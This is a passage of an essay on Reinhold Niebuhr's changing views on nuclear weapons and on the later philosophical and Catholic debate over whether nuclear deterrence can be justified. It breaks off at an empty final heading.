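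An example in chapter 7 gives Niebuhr some further support. The victorious democracies encouraged Japan to adopt a constitution that committed it to permanent pacifism, and within five years they were asking it to rearm against a new enemy. Niebuhr calls the pacifist article "ridiculous". The episode suggests that governments find it hard to stand by a renunciation of arms once they feel threatened, though Japan made this one under foreign occupation.

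Niebuhr agrees with the realists that communism is a cruel tyranny and that America must keep its nuclear threat. But he objects that they treat the evil of communism as permission to use any weapon against it, and so come close to the ruthlessness of the communists, who use power without scruple because they believe their end is ideal. People who reason like this have no cause to ask whether a particular use of force goes too far.

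German rearmament, another case from chapter 7, shows how overconfidence can lead to avoidable guilt. Niebuhr says that American policy was too hasty and gave too little attention to moral and political dangers that Europeans could see. The allies reached a tolerable compromise because the Europeans could object. He quotes a European statesman who feared that Europe might become too weak to correct America's mistakes, and that Americans would be "too idealistic to correct yourself".

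This passes Niebuhr's test for irony because a nation's belief in its innocence helps to produce its guilt. A nation sure of its virtue stops listening and then does wrong it could have avoided. One anxious to preserve its virtue may instead withdraw and leave others undefended, as Niebuhr thought the United States had done between the wars. His ironic reading therefore explains how a nation that believes itself innocent is likely to handle the bomb more convincingly than it explains how the nation came to have one.

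### What would dissolve

In the preface, Niebuhr says that an ironic situation "must dissolve" once people become aware of their part in it, whereas a tragic one does not. If every American had read *Irony* and agreed with it, the belief in American innocence would have dissolved, but the bombs would still have been in the stockpiles, the Soviet Union would still have been hostile, and the allies would have been no safer.

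The situation would then have been only tragic. It might even have been more fully tragic, because Niebuhr says in chapter 8 that a tragic choice is purest when it is deliberate, and people who think they can hold the bomb innocently have not quite faced the choice they are making.

His model for this state of mind is Lincoln, who held to the Union cause in the Civil War but also said that both sides "read the same Bible and pray to the same God" and that neither side's prayers had been fully answered. Lincoln gave up the pretension but kept fighting, and Niebuhr similarly wanted Americans to drop their claim to innocence while keeping the bomb.

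Niebuhr thought awareness could also go wrong. People who glimpse the gap between their claims and their conduct will either feel contrition or insist on the claims more desperately, until "irony turns into pure evil". He thought the communists had already done this by trying to prove that their tyranny was democracy. A nation that attributes every accusation to malice may likewise end up despairing or hating its accusers.

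Classics of Strategy takes Niebuhr to mean that people in an ironic situation cannot recognize it unless someone else points it out. Niebuhr is a little more hopeful, allowing that very self-critical participants can see it and that individuals can stand back from a situation their nation is involved in. But he thinks nations have only rudimentary means of self-criticism, and that people in a bitter struggle are rarely detached enough. He asks whether Tolstoy could have written his ironic account of Napoleon's invasion of Russia during the invasion.

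The irony may therefore end for some citizens long before it ends for the country. A president could regard the atomic threat as a terrible necessity while most voters took it as further proof of American virtue. Niebuhr wanted both president and voters to accept that the dilemma had "no purely moral solution", but that no workable solution could ignore morality. He asked the nation to be ready to use its power, to try to make that power serve justice and interests broader than its own, and never to assume it had fully succeeded. He does not say in chapter 2 when, if ever, a president should use the bomb.

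## What did Niebuhr say the United States should do with the bomb?

Niebuhr never settled on one policy for nuclear weapons. From 1950 he held that the United States had to possess them and threaten to retaliate with them. He changed his mind more than once about first use, which means using nuclear weapons before the opponent does.

| Date | What he would permit | His ground |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Possession for the time being; he was drawn to sharing the secret with the Soviet Union | A ban and a world government were both out of reach, and mistrust was the most urgent danger |
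| April 1946 | No first use and no stockpile | A promise backed by destroying the bombs would prove American good faith |
| 1950 | Building the hydrogen bomb as a deterrent, but not using it first | No state can give up a weapon its survival may depend on, though survival can cost too much |
| 1952 | Possession and threat; he left the question of use open | The country was in danger and its allies relied on it |
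| 1957 | Perhaps small nuclear weapons in limited wars | Containment needed a more flexible strategy |
| 1958 | No use that he could defend | A dozen bombs of the Nagasaki size would ruin the moral claim of the civilization that used them |
| 1959 | Possession, with mutual fear and diplomacy to keep the peace | Both powers had an interest in avoiding annihilation |

### From Hiroshima to a promise of no first use

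Niebuhr had worked out part of his position before the atomic bomb existed. In a 1943 article on the bombing of German cities, quoted in Ian Van Dyke's *‘Serenity’ in an Uncertain Age*, he wrote that once bombing had become an instrument of war, it was "not possible to disavow its use without capitulating to the foe" who would not disavow it. He held this view even though the killing of civilians deeply troubled him.

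In "The Atomic Bomb" (1945), Niebuhr called the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki the culmination of America's own strategy of total war. He also agreed with critics that Americans had "reached the level of Nazi morality" when they justified the bombings by saying they had shortened the war. Van Dyke reads the article as cautious, qualified support for the bombings, while Stirling (2020), in *Reinhold Niebuhr and the Nuclear Dilemma*, emphasizes the article's criticism of them. Niebuhr thought the United States might have shown the Japanese what the bomb could do without killing so many of them, and that the moral advantage of doing so "would have been tremendous".

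The article supports both readings, and the 1943 argument may explain why Niebuhr was so uneasy. That argument applies to an enemy who has the same weapon and refuses to give it up. Japan had no atomic bomb, so the argument could not justify the first atomic attack, though it could justify deterring or answering one.

Two months after Hiroshima, Niebuhr (1945) considered what the United States should do next in *The Atomic Issue*. Government and military officials were emphasizing that only Americans knew how to make the bomb, while the scientists who had built it said that very little of it was secret. Niebuhr agreed with the scientists. The physics had been known for decades, and he estimated that good scientists and technicians in any nation could work out the rest within eighteen months to three years, though the Soviet Union ended up taking four years.

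Many people wanted to outlaw the bomb, and Niebuhr had four objections:

1. Earlier attempts to ban particular weapons had failed, except for poison gas, which armies had given up because it was not much use to them.
2. Inspectors would have to examine every physics laboratory, every mine and almost every type of factory. Such scrutiny would increase mistrust, and a report of cheating might start the war that the ban was meant to prevent.
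3. No ban could treat nations equally when some already knew how to make the bomb and others did not.
4. A ban would keep the bomb out of only the opening stage of a major war. A country that was losing could still build one and use it.

He was no more hopeful about world government, which would have to control two enormously powerful blocs that did not trust each other. He thought it would be easier to set up an authority over ten great powers of roughly equal strength than over two.

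This left policies that might reduce the mistrust. The United States could offer to share the secret, perhaps by setting up international laboratories for nuclear physics, while reopening all its disputes with the Soviet Union. Or it could publish what it knew, since it would soon lose its advantage anyway. Niebuhr found this more feasible than abolishing war or the bomb, but he did not think any American government would dare to try it while Soviet conduct was causing so much anger. He wrote that fear of annihilation ought to have persuaded people to take a radical step, but immediate resentments had more hold on their imagination than a greater but more distant danger.

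By the following spring he had a more definite proposal. In *Editorial Note*, written for *Christianity and Crisis*, Niebuhr (1946) said that giving the secret of the bomb to the United Nations would mean sharing it with the Soviet Union and had become politically impossible. He saw only one alternative left, a "solemn covenant never to use the bomb first", which the United States would back by destroying its stockpile. He told readers that the idea was worth writing to their senators about, and that Americans should remember the tremendous advantage the bomb gave them, however irresponsible the Soviet government might seem. He also warned that, unless the public paid attention, the military side would win the fight in Congress over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy.

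This is the most restrictive advice he gave in these years, and his own objection from six months earlier applies to it. A government facing defeat might break its promise as easily as a treaty. Destroying the stockpile would have helped only a little, because the United States would still have had the factories and the knowledge to make more bombs. But it would have been a sacrifice, so the Soviet Union would have had less reason to dismiss the promise as mere words.

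### The churches and the hydrogen bomb

Niebuhr's editorial also defended *Atomic Warfare and the Christian Faith* (1946), a report by theologians appointed by the Federal Council of Churches, an alliance of American Protestant denominations. The group is usually called the Calhoun Commission, after its chairman. Van Dyke includes Niebuhr among the theologians who used a Federal Council report to condemn the bombing of German and Japanese cities.

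According to Niebuhr, the commission wanted American Christians to repent of the "irresponsible use of the bomb without warning" and to show it by paying for relief work in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some Christians objected to confessing guilt toward an enemy they had rightly defeated. Niebuhr replied that many Christians had thought before the war that the country was not righteous enough to defend justice, and many now thought victory had proved it righteous. He thought both were wrong. In his view, the country had been obliged to defend justice even though it was not righteous enough to do so, and it should admit this at the moment of victory.

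His view of the Soviet Union hardened soon afterward. In October 1946 he attacked Henry Wallace, a former vice president who wanted a more conciliatory policy, in *Life* magazine. A few months later he compared conciliation of the Soviet Union to the appeasement of Hitler. According to *Who's Afraid of Atomic Bombs?* (Grieve-Carlson, 2007), he argued during the Soviet blockade of Berlin that the West had to break the blockade, even at the risk of war, to preserve the balance of power in Europe. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, an American promise to destroy its stockpile would have left only the Soviet Union with the bomb, and Niebuhr did not return to the idea in his writing on the hydrogen bomb.

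Truman's decision in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb divided the churches. TIME reported that the Vatican's newspaper had indicated he had no other practicable course. The executive committee of the Federal Council could not reach agreement, and some members felt the weapon did not present "a new and different moral issue". The World Council of Churches' appeal against the bomb, *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), warned governments of "world suicide".

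Niebuhr thought the United States should build the hydrogen bomb but promise not to use it first. According to Stirling, he defended developing it purely as a deterrent in "The Hydrogen Bomb". If only one side had the weapon, it could threaten the other without fear of retaliation, so the United States needed one even if it never meant to strike first. Niebuhr held that no state could refuse a weapon that might ensure its survival, but he also wondered whether a nation might at some point "purchase its life too dearly".

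That remark seems to conflict with *Irony*, where Niebuhr wrote two years later that nations cannot prefer a noble death to a morally ambiguous survival. The two statements are compatible if the later one describes what nations are able to do. A nation might be unable to choose death even when the acts that would save it are unjustifiable. The earlier remark still implies that survival cannot justify every use of the bomb, and Niebuhr made it before anyone had exploded a thermonuclear weapon.

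In December 1950, soon after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, a second commission reported to the Federal Council of Churches. Its chairman was Angus Dun, an Episcopal bishop, and its sixteen members were clergy and laymen. *The Christian Conscience and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1950), its report, concluded that if an enemy used atomic weapons against the United States or its friends in Europe or Asia, "it could be justifiable for our Government to use them in retaliation".

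TIME's *How About the Bomb* set this statement beside the opinions of other clergy, and it falls somewhere in the middle. Edmund Walsh, a Jesuit at Georgetown University, thought the president could use the bomb first if he had sound reason to believe that an enemy was about to attack, because morality did not require nations to wait for the first blow. Seventy-eight ministers in western New York opposed any use of it. Sixty Methodist ministers in Michigan went further and protested against "the use or the threat of the use" of the bomb, which would have ruled out deterrence as well. The Dun Commission accepted retaliation, in cautious wording.

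Van Dyke, relying on the historian Campbell Craig, says that Niebuhr used the 1950 report to allow for a just nuclear war in defense of American democracy. The sentence that *TIME* printed is narrower, since it covers only a reply to an atomic attack. It leaves open whether the reply could fall on cities, and what the United States should do if Soviet armies invaded Western Europe without using atomic weapons. Niebuhr's promise not to strike first with the hydrogen bomb did not settle how to respond to such an invasion, because in 1950 he had made no such promise about the smaller atomic bombs the country already had.

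Niebuhr and Dun later issued a joint statement of the non-pacifist position on war. Members of the historic peace churches replied to it in *God Establishes Both Peace and Justice*.

In February 1951 Niebuhr wrote that the United States should build up such a "preponderance of political, moral and military strength" that the Soviet Union would not risk an attack. He listed military strength last, which seems to reflect his priorities. The year before, in *World Politics*, he had said that American preponderance lay chiefly in the unity and the moral and economic health of the non-communist world. In another 1951 article he said that military force could not defeat communism, which drew its appeal from desperation and social confusion in Asia and elsewhere.

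### Limited nuclear war

Niebuhr had accepted the nuclear threat in *Irony*, but he disliked the policy of massive retaliation that the Eisenhower administration adopted two years later. Stirling explains his objection through prestige, which for Niebuhr meant a government's reputation for maintaining order and justice. Niebuhr thought force could restrain people but not win their consent, so a country that relied too heavily on force would lose the authority that made its power effective. By treating every communist advance as a threat to the United States, John Foster Dulles committed American resources to marginal disputes and alienated neutral countries whose good opinion the United States needed.

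A policy of massive retaliation also left a president with few options between protest and all-out nuclear war. In *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), Henry Kissinger, then a scholar at Harvard, argued that the United States should prepare for smaller wars and selectively use tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than enemy cities. Niebuhr reviewed the book very favorably. Although both powers had possessed hydrogen weapons for several years by 1957, he was still willing to consider fighting with small nuclear weapons.

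He soon changed his mind. In "The Moral Insecurity of Our Security" (1958), he described his horror at learning that these tactical weapons could be as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. "Our physical survival seemed now to involve our moral annihilation," he wrote. He added that even without the hydrogen bomb, dropping a dozen Nagasaki-sized bombs on Europe and Asia would destroy "any moral claim for our civilisation".

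In 1950 he had only wondered whether a nation might go too far in order to survive, and now he had named an act that would go too far. A dozen such weapons would have been a small part of either side's arsenal at the time. His objection also concerned what Americans would have done, whether or not their own cities survived. He did not turn to disarmament, however. He saw no security in either the weapons that realists recommended or the disarmament proposals that attracted idealists.

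### Coexistence

In *The Structure of Nations and Empires* (1959), Niebuhr looked for some security in the relationship between the two powers. He wrote that unless they annihilated each other, they would have to accept living together. He considered this easier than abolishing nuclear weapons, though less exciting to idealists, because neither government had to give up something it thought necessary to its survival. Stirling, who quotes the book at length, considers it Niebuhr's best account of what nuclear weapons meant for Christian realism.

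Niebuhr's model was the end of Europe's religious wars. Catholic and Protestant rulers agreed that each would decide the religion of his own territory and that others would not interfere, though they did not yet agree to tolerate each other's beliefs. This gave both sides a rest from a war that neither could win, and over many years their societies became tolerant. Niebuhr hoped that the United States and the Soviet Union might similarly stop trying to defeat each other and let time reduce their hostility. Meanwhile, "the fear of mutual annihilation and the processes of diplomacy" might prevent a war.

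The comparison has a weakness, because European rulers broke their religious truces repeatedly, sometimes with terrible results, and eventually made better ones, while two nuclear powers might not survive the first failure. Niebuhr needed the peace to hold the whole time the rivals were learning to live together, and he proposed to keep it through fear and diplomacy.

Niebuhr's friend Hans Morgenthau wanted a more radical change in policy. In *The Intellectual and Moral Dilemma of History*, a review of the book, Morgenthau (1960) praised Niebuhr for showing how closely the Soviet empire resembled earlier ones. But he thought nuclear weapons had made the only structural change in international relations since history began. Until then, a government could treat war as a gamble, since even a defeated nation usually survived and its losses bore some relation to what it had hoped to win. A nuclear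 war could destroy the nation along with everything it was fighting for. Morgenthau concluded that policy would have to change just as radically, although he did not say in the review what the new policy should be.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 revived the subject in *Christianity and Crisis*, where Niebuhr's colleagues debated whether any nuclear war could be justified. John Bennett, president of Union Theological Seminary and co-chairman of the journal's editorial board, argued in *Christian Ethics and International Affairs* (1963) that nuclear war would cause hundreds of millions of casualties and would probably also destroy free institutions and the moral and political conditions on which American values depended. On this view, a nuclear war could not save what it was supposed to defend, which is very close to what Niebuhr had written in 1958.

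Niebuhr continued to support containing the Soviet Union, and Stirling cites a 1963 essay, "The Nuclear Dilemma", to show this. He also criticized American military involvement in Southeast Asia from as early as 1955 until his death in 1971, for much the same reasons that he disliked massive retaliation. He thought the country was relying on force in places where it lacked the moral and political support to make force effective.

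### Did the hydrogen bomb break his realism?

Campbell Craig argues in *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003) that thermonuclear weapons destroyed the main part of Niebuhr's political philosophy. Niebuhr had taught that nations would always compete and would sometimes go to war. Craig argues that Niebuhr could no longer justify accepting this once war meant the end of both sides, and that he had no alternative to offer.

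Grieve-Carlson explains the reasoning more fully in a review of the book. Realists hold that a state must put its own survival first and be ready to fight for it as a last resort. A state that was losing a limited nuclear war would therefore use larger weapons before it accepted destruction, so nobody could count on the war staying limited. Niebuhr rejected surprise attack and massive retaliation on moral grounds. If he also had to give up limited nuclear war, he had no acceptable way to use nuclear weapons at all, and realism failed because it depended on the readiness to use force. In the long run, peace seemed to require a world state, which Niebuhr thought very unlikely.

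Robert Williams had made a milder criticism in 1986. He thought Christian realism by itself offered no more hope of escaping the nuclear dilemma than idealism did.

Stirling replies that such critics overlook the second half of Niebuhr's argument. Niebuhr began with the fact that nations are selfish, but he then asked what statesmen could do about it. They could look for policies that served both their own country and others, as the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe had done, and they could persuade their citizens to take a broader view of the national interest. Craig finds a "resigned and despairing tone" in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), but Stirling points to a passage in which Niebuhr asks decent people to "beguile, deflect, harness and restrain self-interest" for the sake of the community. If this was already part of Niebuhr's realism, he could remain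 a realist while applying it to the nuclear danger. The two superpowers shared an interest in avoiding annihilation.

Other writers also find continuity. Van Dyke sees Niebuhr's apparent inconsistency as a rigorous search for moral choices in a troubled world. *God Blinked but Herman Didn't* says the nuclear menace "added bite" to what Niebuhr already believed about the ambiguity of human action. Erwin finds one theological vision in Niebuhr's work from 1941 to the writing of *Irony*. But Erwin's study stops before the first thermonuclear test, and Van Dyke deals mostly with the same years, so neither does much to answer a claim about the later 1950s.

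The dated texts count against Craig on the role of the hydrogen bomb. Niebuhr was already writing about "the threat of mutual annihilation" in October 1945. In 1946 he proposed a promise not to use the atomic bomb first, and in 1950 he proposed the same for the hydrogen bomb, two years before anyone had tested one. In 1957, when both sides had hydrogen weapons, he was more willing to consider using nuclear weapons than he had been in 1946. When he finally recoiled from the idea, he said that atomic bombs of the 1945 type would ruin America's moral claim "even without the hydrogen bomb". He was shocked to learn how destructive the supposedly small weapons were.

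Craig's argument also depends on a stricter realism than Niebuhr's. Grieve-Carlson lists among the realist school's premises that moral values should not constrain foreign policy. Niebuhr never accepted this. He had supported war against Hitler to defend democratic civilization, and his worry about a nation sacrificing too much to survive makes no sense if survival is the highest value. He could therefore judge a particular use of force indefensible without contradicting himself.

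Stirling also dates Niebuhr's recognition of a common interest in avoiding nuclear war too late. He places it later in the 1950s, as Niebuhr grasped how dangerous such a war would be, but Niebuhr had already said in *The Atomic Issue* that no policy would work unless it found a way to bridge the gulf between the Soviet Union and the West. Niebuhr changed his mind more about how far to trust fear. In 1945 he thought people would pay more attention to their quarrels than to the risk of annihilation, but in 1959 he expected that risk to help keep the peace. By then the two powers had spent ten years armed against each other without using the bomb, which may have encouraged him.

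The texts mostly suggest that Niebuhr's view of politics stayed the same, but Craig is right that his defense of using the bomb broke down in 1958. Until then Niebuhr could say that a nation might have to use the bomb to survive, and that it would be guilty but not wrong to do so. After he learned what even small nuclear weapons would do, he could no longer defend using any. Stirling shows how Niebuhr hoped the two powers would avoid a nuclear war, but that doesn't settle what the United States should do if one began. In 1959 Niebuhr was still relying on the fear of retaliation, although he had said the year before that the country could not retaliate on any large scale without destroying its moral claim.

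## Can it be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do?

Niebuhr wrote of "prospective guilt" but did not say whether a nation becomes guilty only by killing civilians or also by being ready to kill them. Deterrence works only if a government is ready to kill civilians in great numbers, though its purpose is to prevent this from ever happening. If only the killing makes a nation guilty, one that deters its enemies forever is never guilty. But if readiness is also enough, the United States was already guilty in 1952, although it had not dropped an atomic bomb on anyone since Nagasaki.

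Niebuhr's wording leaves it unclear whether the threat is itself an evil or only risks one. To "court" guilt is to risk it, and in chapter 2 he says the country will cover itself with guilt "if we should use" the bomb. But he also calls the threat itself tragic, which in his sense makes it an evil before anyone carries it out. Philosophers and theologians later examined the question much more carefully than he had.

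### The case against the threat

Jeff McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, sets out the best-known argument against nuclear deterrence before criticizing it. It has three premises:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a country has to threaten in order to deter.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
3. Deterrence requires a conditional intention to use the weapons in those ways.

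A conditional intention is a settled readiness to act if certain circumstances arise. If all three premises are true, deterrence is wrong even when it succeeds and nobody fires a weapon.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe did much to establish the first premise. When Oxford proposed to give President Truman an honorary degree, she objected in a privately printed pamphlet, *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956). For people to choose to kill the innocent "as a means to their ends is always ...", she wrote, and she thought Truman had done this at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *War and Murder* (1961) she explained whom she meant by the innocent. In her view, an army may attack people who are fighting unjustly, along with their supply lines and arms factories. It may not attack people who are only growing crops or making clothes, even if their work keeps the enemy country alive.

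Anscombe accepted the principle of double effect, which distinguishes harm that people intend from harm they only foresee. Under this principle, a doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller knowing that it could shorten his life. But she thought Catholics were abusing the principle to excuse the bombing of cities. She knew a Catholic boy whose schoolmaster had told him that the victims at Hiroshima and Nagasaki were there by accident. She answered that people intend the means they choose, whatever they tell themselves.

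The second premise extends this from acts to plans. Germain Grisez (1982), in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, compares a nuclear power to a terrorist with a bomb who will kill himself and others unless he gets what he wants. The terrorist hopes that nobody will die, but Grisez considers him a murderer already, because putting a condition on the killing doesn't make him any less willing to do it.

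Grisez relied on official documents for the third premise. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for much of the 1960s, had written that deterrence means "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor", for his society as well as his armed forces. A later military posture statement included a promise of retaliation "focused on Soviet values". In deterrence jargon, "values" meant people and property rather than military forces.

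Grisez developed the argument at book length with the legal philosopher John Finnis and the philosopher Joseph Boyle in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that the United States, Britain and France all depended on threats to destroy cities, either one at a time, in return for the loss of their own, or all together in a final retaliation. Only France admitted that it was threatening populations. The three men concluded that the Western powers had to disarm at once, without waiting for the Soviet Union.

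According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism* predicts that a disarmed West would keep its independence only on Soviet terms, as Finland had, or at worst share the fate of Poland and Czechoslovakia. The book argues that Western governments had a duty to resist Soviet domination but no right to do so by nuclear deterrence. The theologian James Turner Johnson, reviewing the book, found its case so compelling within its own framework that "it hardly matters that it is wrong". He thought it mistook a principle that grew out of history and prudence for an absolute commandment not to slay the innocent.

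### Bluffing, and aiming at armies

Some defenders of deterrence accept that it is wrong for a country to intend to destroy cities, but argue that deterrence doesn't require that intention. A president could threaten retaliation in public and privately resolve never to order it. The French Catholic bishops seem to have reasoned this way in 1983, when they held that the West had to threaten the Soviet Union with mass destruction but that carrying out the threat would be a sin.

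But a president cannot bluff alone. Missile submarine crews have to be ready to fire on order, and officers choose and train them for that. If everyone down the chain of command were bluffing, McMahan argues, the enemy would soon find out. A candidate for office also could not promise voters that the threat would be a bluff. Grisez grants that a president who secretly decided not to fire would deserve personal credit, but the country would still be publicly committed to killing millions.

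The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey tried to change what the country threatened. According to *Waiting for Armageddon*, an essay on the theology and ethics of deterrence, he argued that strikes on military targets could limit civilian deaths to a tolerable side effect. A country could then carry out its threat without committing murder, so intending to do so would not be wrong.

This was hard to believe, because American planners had identified sixty military targets within the city of Moscow alone. Grisez also objected in principle that if the prospect of millions of civilian deaths is what frightens the enemy, those deaths are part of how the policy works, not a side effect. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the prospect of civilian deaths to deter, but not to a country that could deter its enemy by threatening only the enemy's armed forces. Grisez thought that would require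 the ability to fight and win a large nuclear war, and he doubted that the United States could acquire it.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, concedes that the intention is real and that retaliation would be wrong. He argues that forming the intention can be right anyway. His argument covers what he calls a "special deterrent situation", in which a defender correctly believes four things:

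- He probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent a terrible and unjust attack.
- The intention would very likely prevent it.
- The attack and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, in roughly equal amounts, or else the retaliation would do less.
- If the attack came anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka also assumes that when a vast amount of harm is at stake and people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, a person should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He worded that last condition so that people who believe some acts are always forbidden could accept the assumption too. It follows that the defender should form the intention, so the second premise of the argument against deterrence is false in this kind of case.

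His explanation is that intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention also affects what other people do. If the deterrent works, there is never an occasion to act on the intention. A person can therefore want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

Kavka also argues that a rational and good person could not form this intention just by deciding to, since she would know she had conclusive reasons not to retaliate if the threat failed. To protect millions of people, she might have to corrupt herself, perhaps through some kind of reeducation, until she cared more about revenge than about innocent lives. He adds that a government already corrupt enough to have the intention might do wrong by reforming.

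Kavka admits that this is disturbing, and imagines someone who refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen. He says we respect this person's love of virtue but suspect him of caring too much about his own purity. Niebuhr had the same suspicion of the idealists who would give up power to preserve "the purity of our soul".

Grisez would reject the assumption, because he thinks a will to kill the innocent is itself evil, however small the risk of acting on it. Kavka acknowledges that anyone who forbids intentions as absolutely as acts can escape his paradoxes. Nuclear deterrence also may not meet the third condition of Kavka's own argument, which requires retaliation to do about as much harm as the attack or less. He says that nuclear retaliation might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

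### From intention to risk

McMahan doubts that deterrence should be judged by intention. He imagines two small countries, each facing a hostile nuclear power. The leaders of Sinceria fully intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have heard the argument against conditional intentions and deliberately leave the matter undecided, though they know they might fire under pressure. Incertia's enemy senses the hesitation and is more likely to attack, so Incertia is more likely than Sinceria to use its weapons. McMahan finds it absurd that the argument condemns only Sinceria.

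He also points out that if both the act and the intention are absolutely forbidden, successfully deterring a war is as wrong as destroying cities. If the intention is wrong but not absolutely forbidden, its good effects might outweigh the wrong, and the argument no longer settles whether deterrence is wrong.

McMahan argues instead that it is normally wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that risks its being done in one's name. Citizens who vote for deterrence accept some chance that their government will kill millions of innocent people with their authorization. This principle still concerns what we may do as well as what happens, but it is not absolute, so whether deterrence is justified depends partly on how large the risk is and what would happen without it.

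This fits Niebuhr's phrase well. A nation that "courts" guilt risks becoming guilty, and it has more to answer for when the risk is greater.

Here is an example of the weighing, with invented numbers. Suppose a country that makes no nuclear threat has a 20% chance of a war that kills 10 million people. If it makes the threat, the chance of war falls to 1%, but the war would kill 500 million. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives the expected deaths, which is the average toll if the same gamble were repeated many times.

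| Policy | Chance of war | Deaths if war comes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 20% | 10 million | 2 million |
| Threat | 1% | 500 million | 5 million |
| Threat, at break-even | 0.4% | 500 million | 2 million |
| Threat, at a lower risk | 0.1% | 500 million | 0.5 million |

The threat makes war twenty times less likely but fifty times more deadly, so on these figures it increases expected deaths. It would reduce them only if the chance of war with the threat in place were below 0.4% over forty years, or about one in ten thousand each year. This threshold depends heavily on how deadly a war would be without the threat. If that war would kill 50 million people, the threshold rises to 2%.

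Comparing expected deaths leaves out liberty, which most defenders of deterrence said they were protecting, and it leaves out who does the killing. Without the threat, the country in the example does not use nuclear weapons on anyone, but by making the threat it accepts a 1% chance of a war in which it may kill hundreds of millions of people itself. McMahan would count this heavily against the threat even below 0.4%. Grisez would reject the calculation altogether, because he thinks there is no common scale for weighing Soviet domination against mass death.

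Joseph Nye gave consequences more weight than Grisez did, but he did not judge by them alone. He had run nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration and wondered whether his work was morally justified, and he wrote *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) largely to answer that question. Looking back on the book in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) still judges policies by their motives, means and consequences together, and describes himself as a consequentialist who counts the long-term damage from breaking good rules.

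Nye's difficulty, which he calls the usability paradox, is that a nuclear weapon deters only if there is some prospect of its use, but making it easier to use makes a catastrophe more likely. He therefore accepts deterrence on conditions, which he states as five maxims. Governments should treat self-defense as a just but limited cause, never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, and minimize harm to innocent people. They should also reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term and their reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

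The writer Jonathan Schell argued that people incur the full guilt of human extinction "merely by preparing to do the deed". Nye replies that this depends on whether nuclear war is inevitable. He thinks human choices can bring the risk close to zero, though he admits that nobody knows the probabilities. His maxims give governments a direction to move in, but no threshold for how low the risk must be before the threat is justified, and the answer in the example depends on that threshold.

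### Walzer's emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer accepted the rule against killing civilians but allowed an exception. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a community may break the rule in a "supreme emergency", when it faces defeat and the stakes are extraordinarily high. His main example was Britain's bombing of German cities when a Nazi victory seemed possible. Even then, he wrote, the crews had to bear guilt because they had "killed unjustly", though they had done what their office required.

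David Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, says that Walzer reluctantly approved of nuclear deterrence as well. Walzer reasoned that we threaten evil in order not to do it, and that doing it would be so terrible that the threat seems defensible by comparison. McMahan calls this "evidently absurd", because a country that gave up its nuclear weapons could not use them at all. McMahan is right if Walzer means only our own conduct. The threat might still stop other countries from using their weapons, but that argument relies on consequences, so Walzer needs some estimate of the risk.

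The comparison with Britain is also awkward because the danger of a Nazi victory passed within a few years, while nuclear powers have kept up their threats for decades. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, a later essay on Walzer's idea, considers whether a country's enemies could appeal to it too. The Soviet government could certainly have said that it faced the destruction of its society. If every nuclear power is always in a supreme emergency, the exception always applies and the rule no longer restrains any of them.

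### The bishops and the popes

Catholic leaders at first tolerated deterrence as a temporary measure. In a 1982 message to the United Nations, Pope John Paul II said that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step toward disarmament. The American bishops took a similar position in their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, and set three conditions. Countries could have nuclear weapons only to deter, they could have no more than they needed for that, and they had to make progress toward disarmament in the meantime. The bishops called deterrence a "transitional strategy", a phrase Scott Sagan quotes in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*.

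In the same letter, the bishops wrote that it was "not morally acceptable to intend to kill the innocent" in order to deter nuclear war. McMahan thinks they did not really believe the threat was as wrong as the act, because they would never have conditionally accepted burning cities. The British philosopher Barrie Paskins defended gradual disarmament by comparing nuclear deterrence to an adulterous affair with a woman who might kill herself if her lover left. The affair is wrong, but it would also be wrong to end it overnight.

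Grisez had rejected this sort of compromise the year before the letter. In traditional Catholic teaching, he wrote, a government may tolerate other people's wrongdoing, as when it permits false religions for the sake of religious liberty, but it cannot tolerate wrongdoing that it chooses itself. If deterrence is wrong because of the intention behind it, Grisez seems to be right. The bishops' conditions make more sense if deterrence is wrong because of the risk, since smaller arsenals and progress on disarmament might well reduce that risk.

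The Vatican eventually stopped tolerating deterrence. *Waiting for Armageddon* dates the change to 2013, when the Holy See signaled that deterrence had become an excuse for not disarming. In 2017 the Holy See took part in the United Nations conference that drafted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it was among the first to sign and ratify the treaty. Later that year Pope Francis told a Vatican conference that the threat of using nuclear weapons, as well as their possession, "is to be firmly condemned".

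Francis reached the same practical conclusion as Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, but apparently for different reasons. *Waiting for Armageddon* presents his statement as a judgment that the system of deterrence had lost its legitimacy because governments were not meeting the bishops' conditions and the world had become less stable. On this reading, he applied John Paul's test to new facts and found that deterrence failed it. He also condemned possession, which goes further than an argument about intention can, since a country might own nuclear weapons without having decided to use them.

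### Niebuhr's answer

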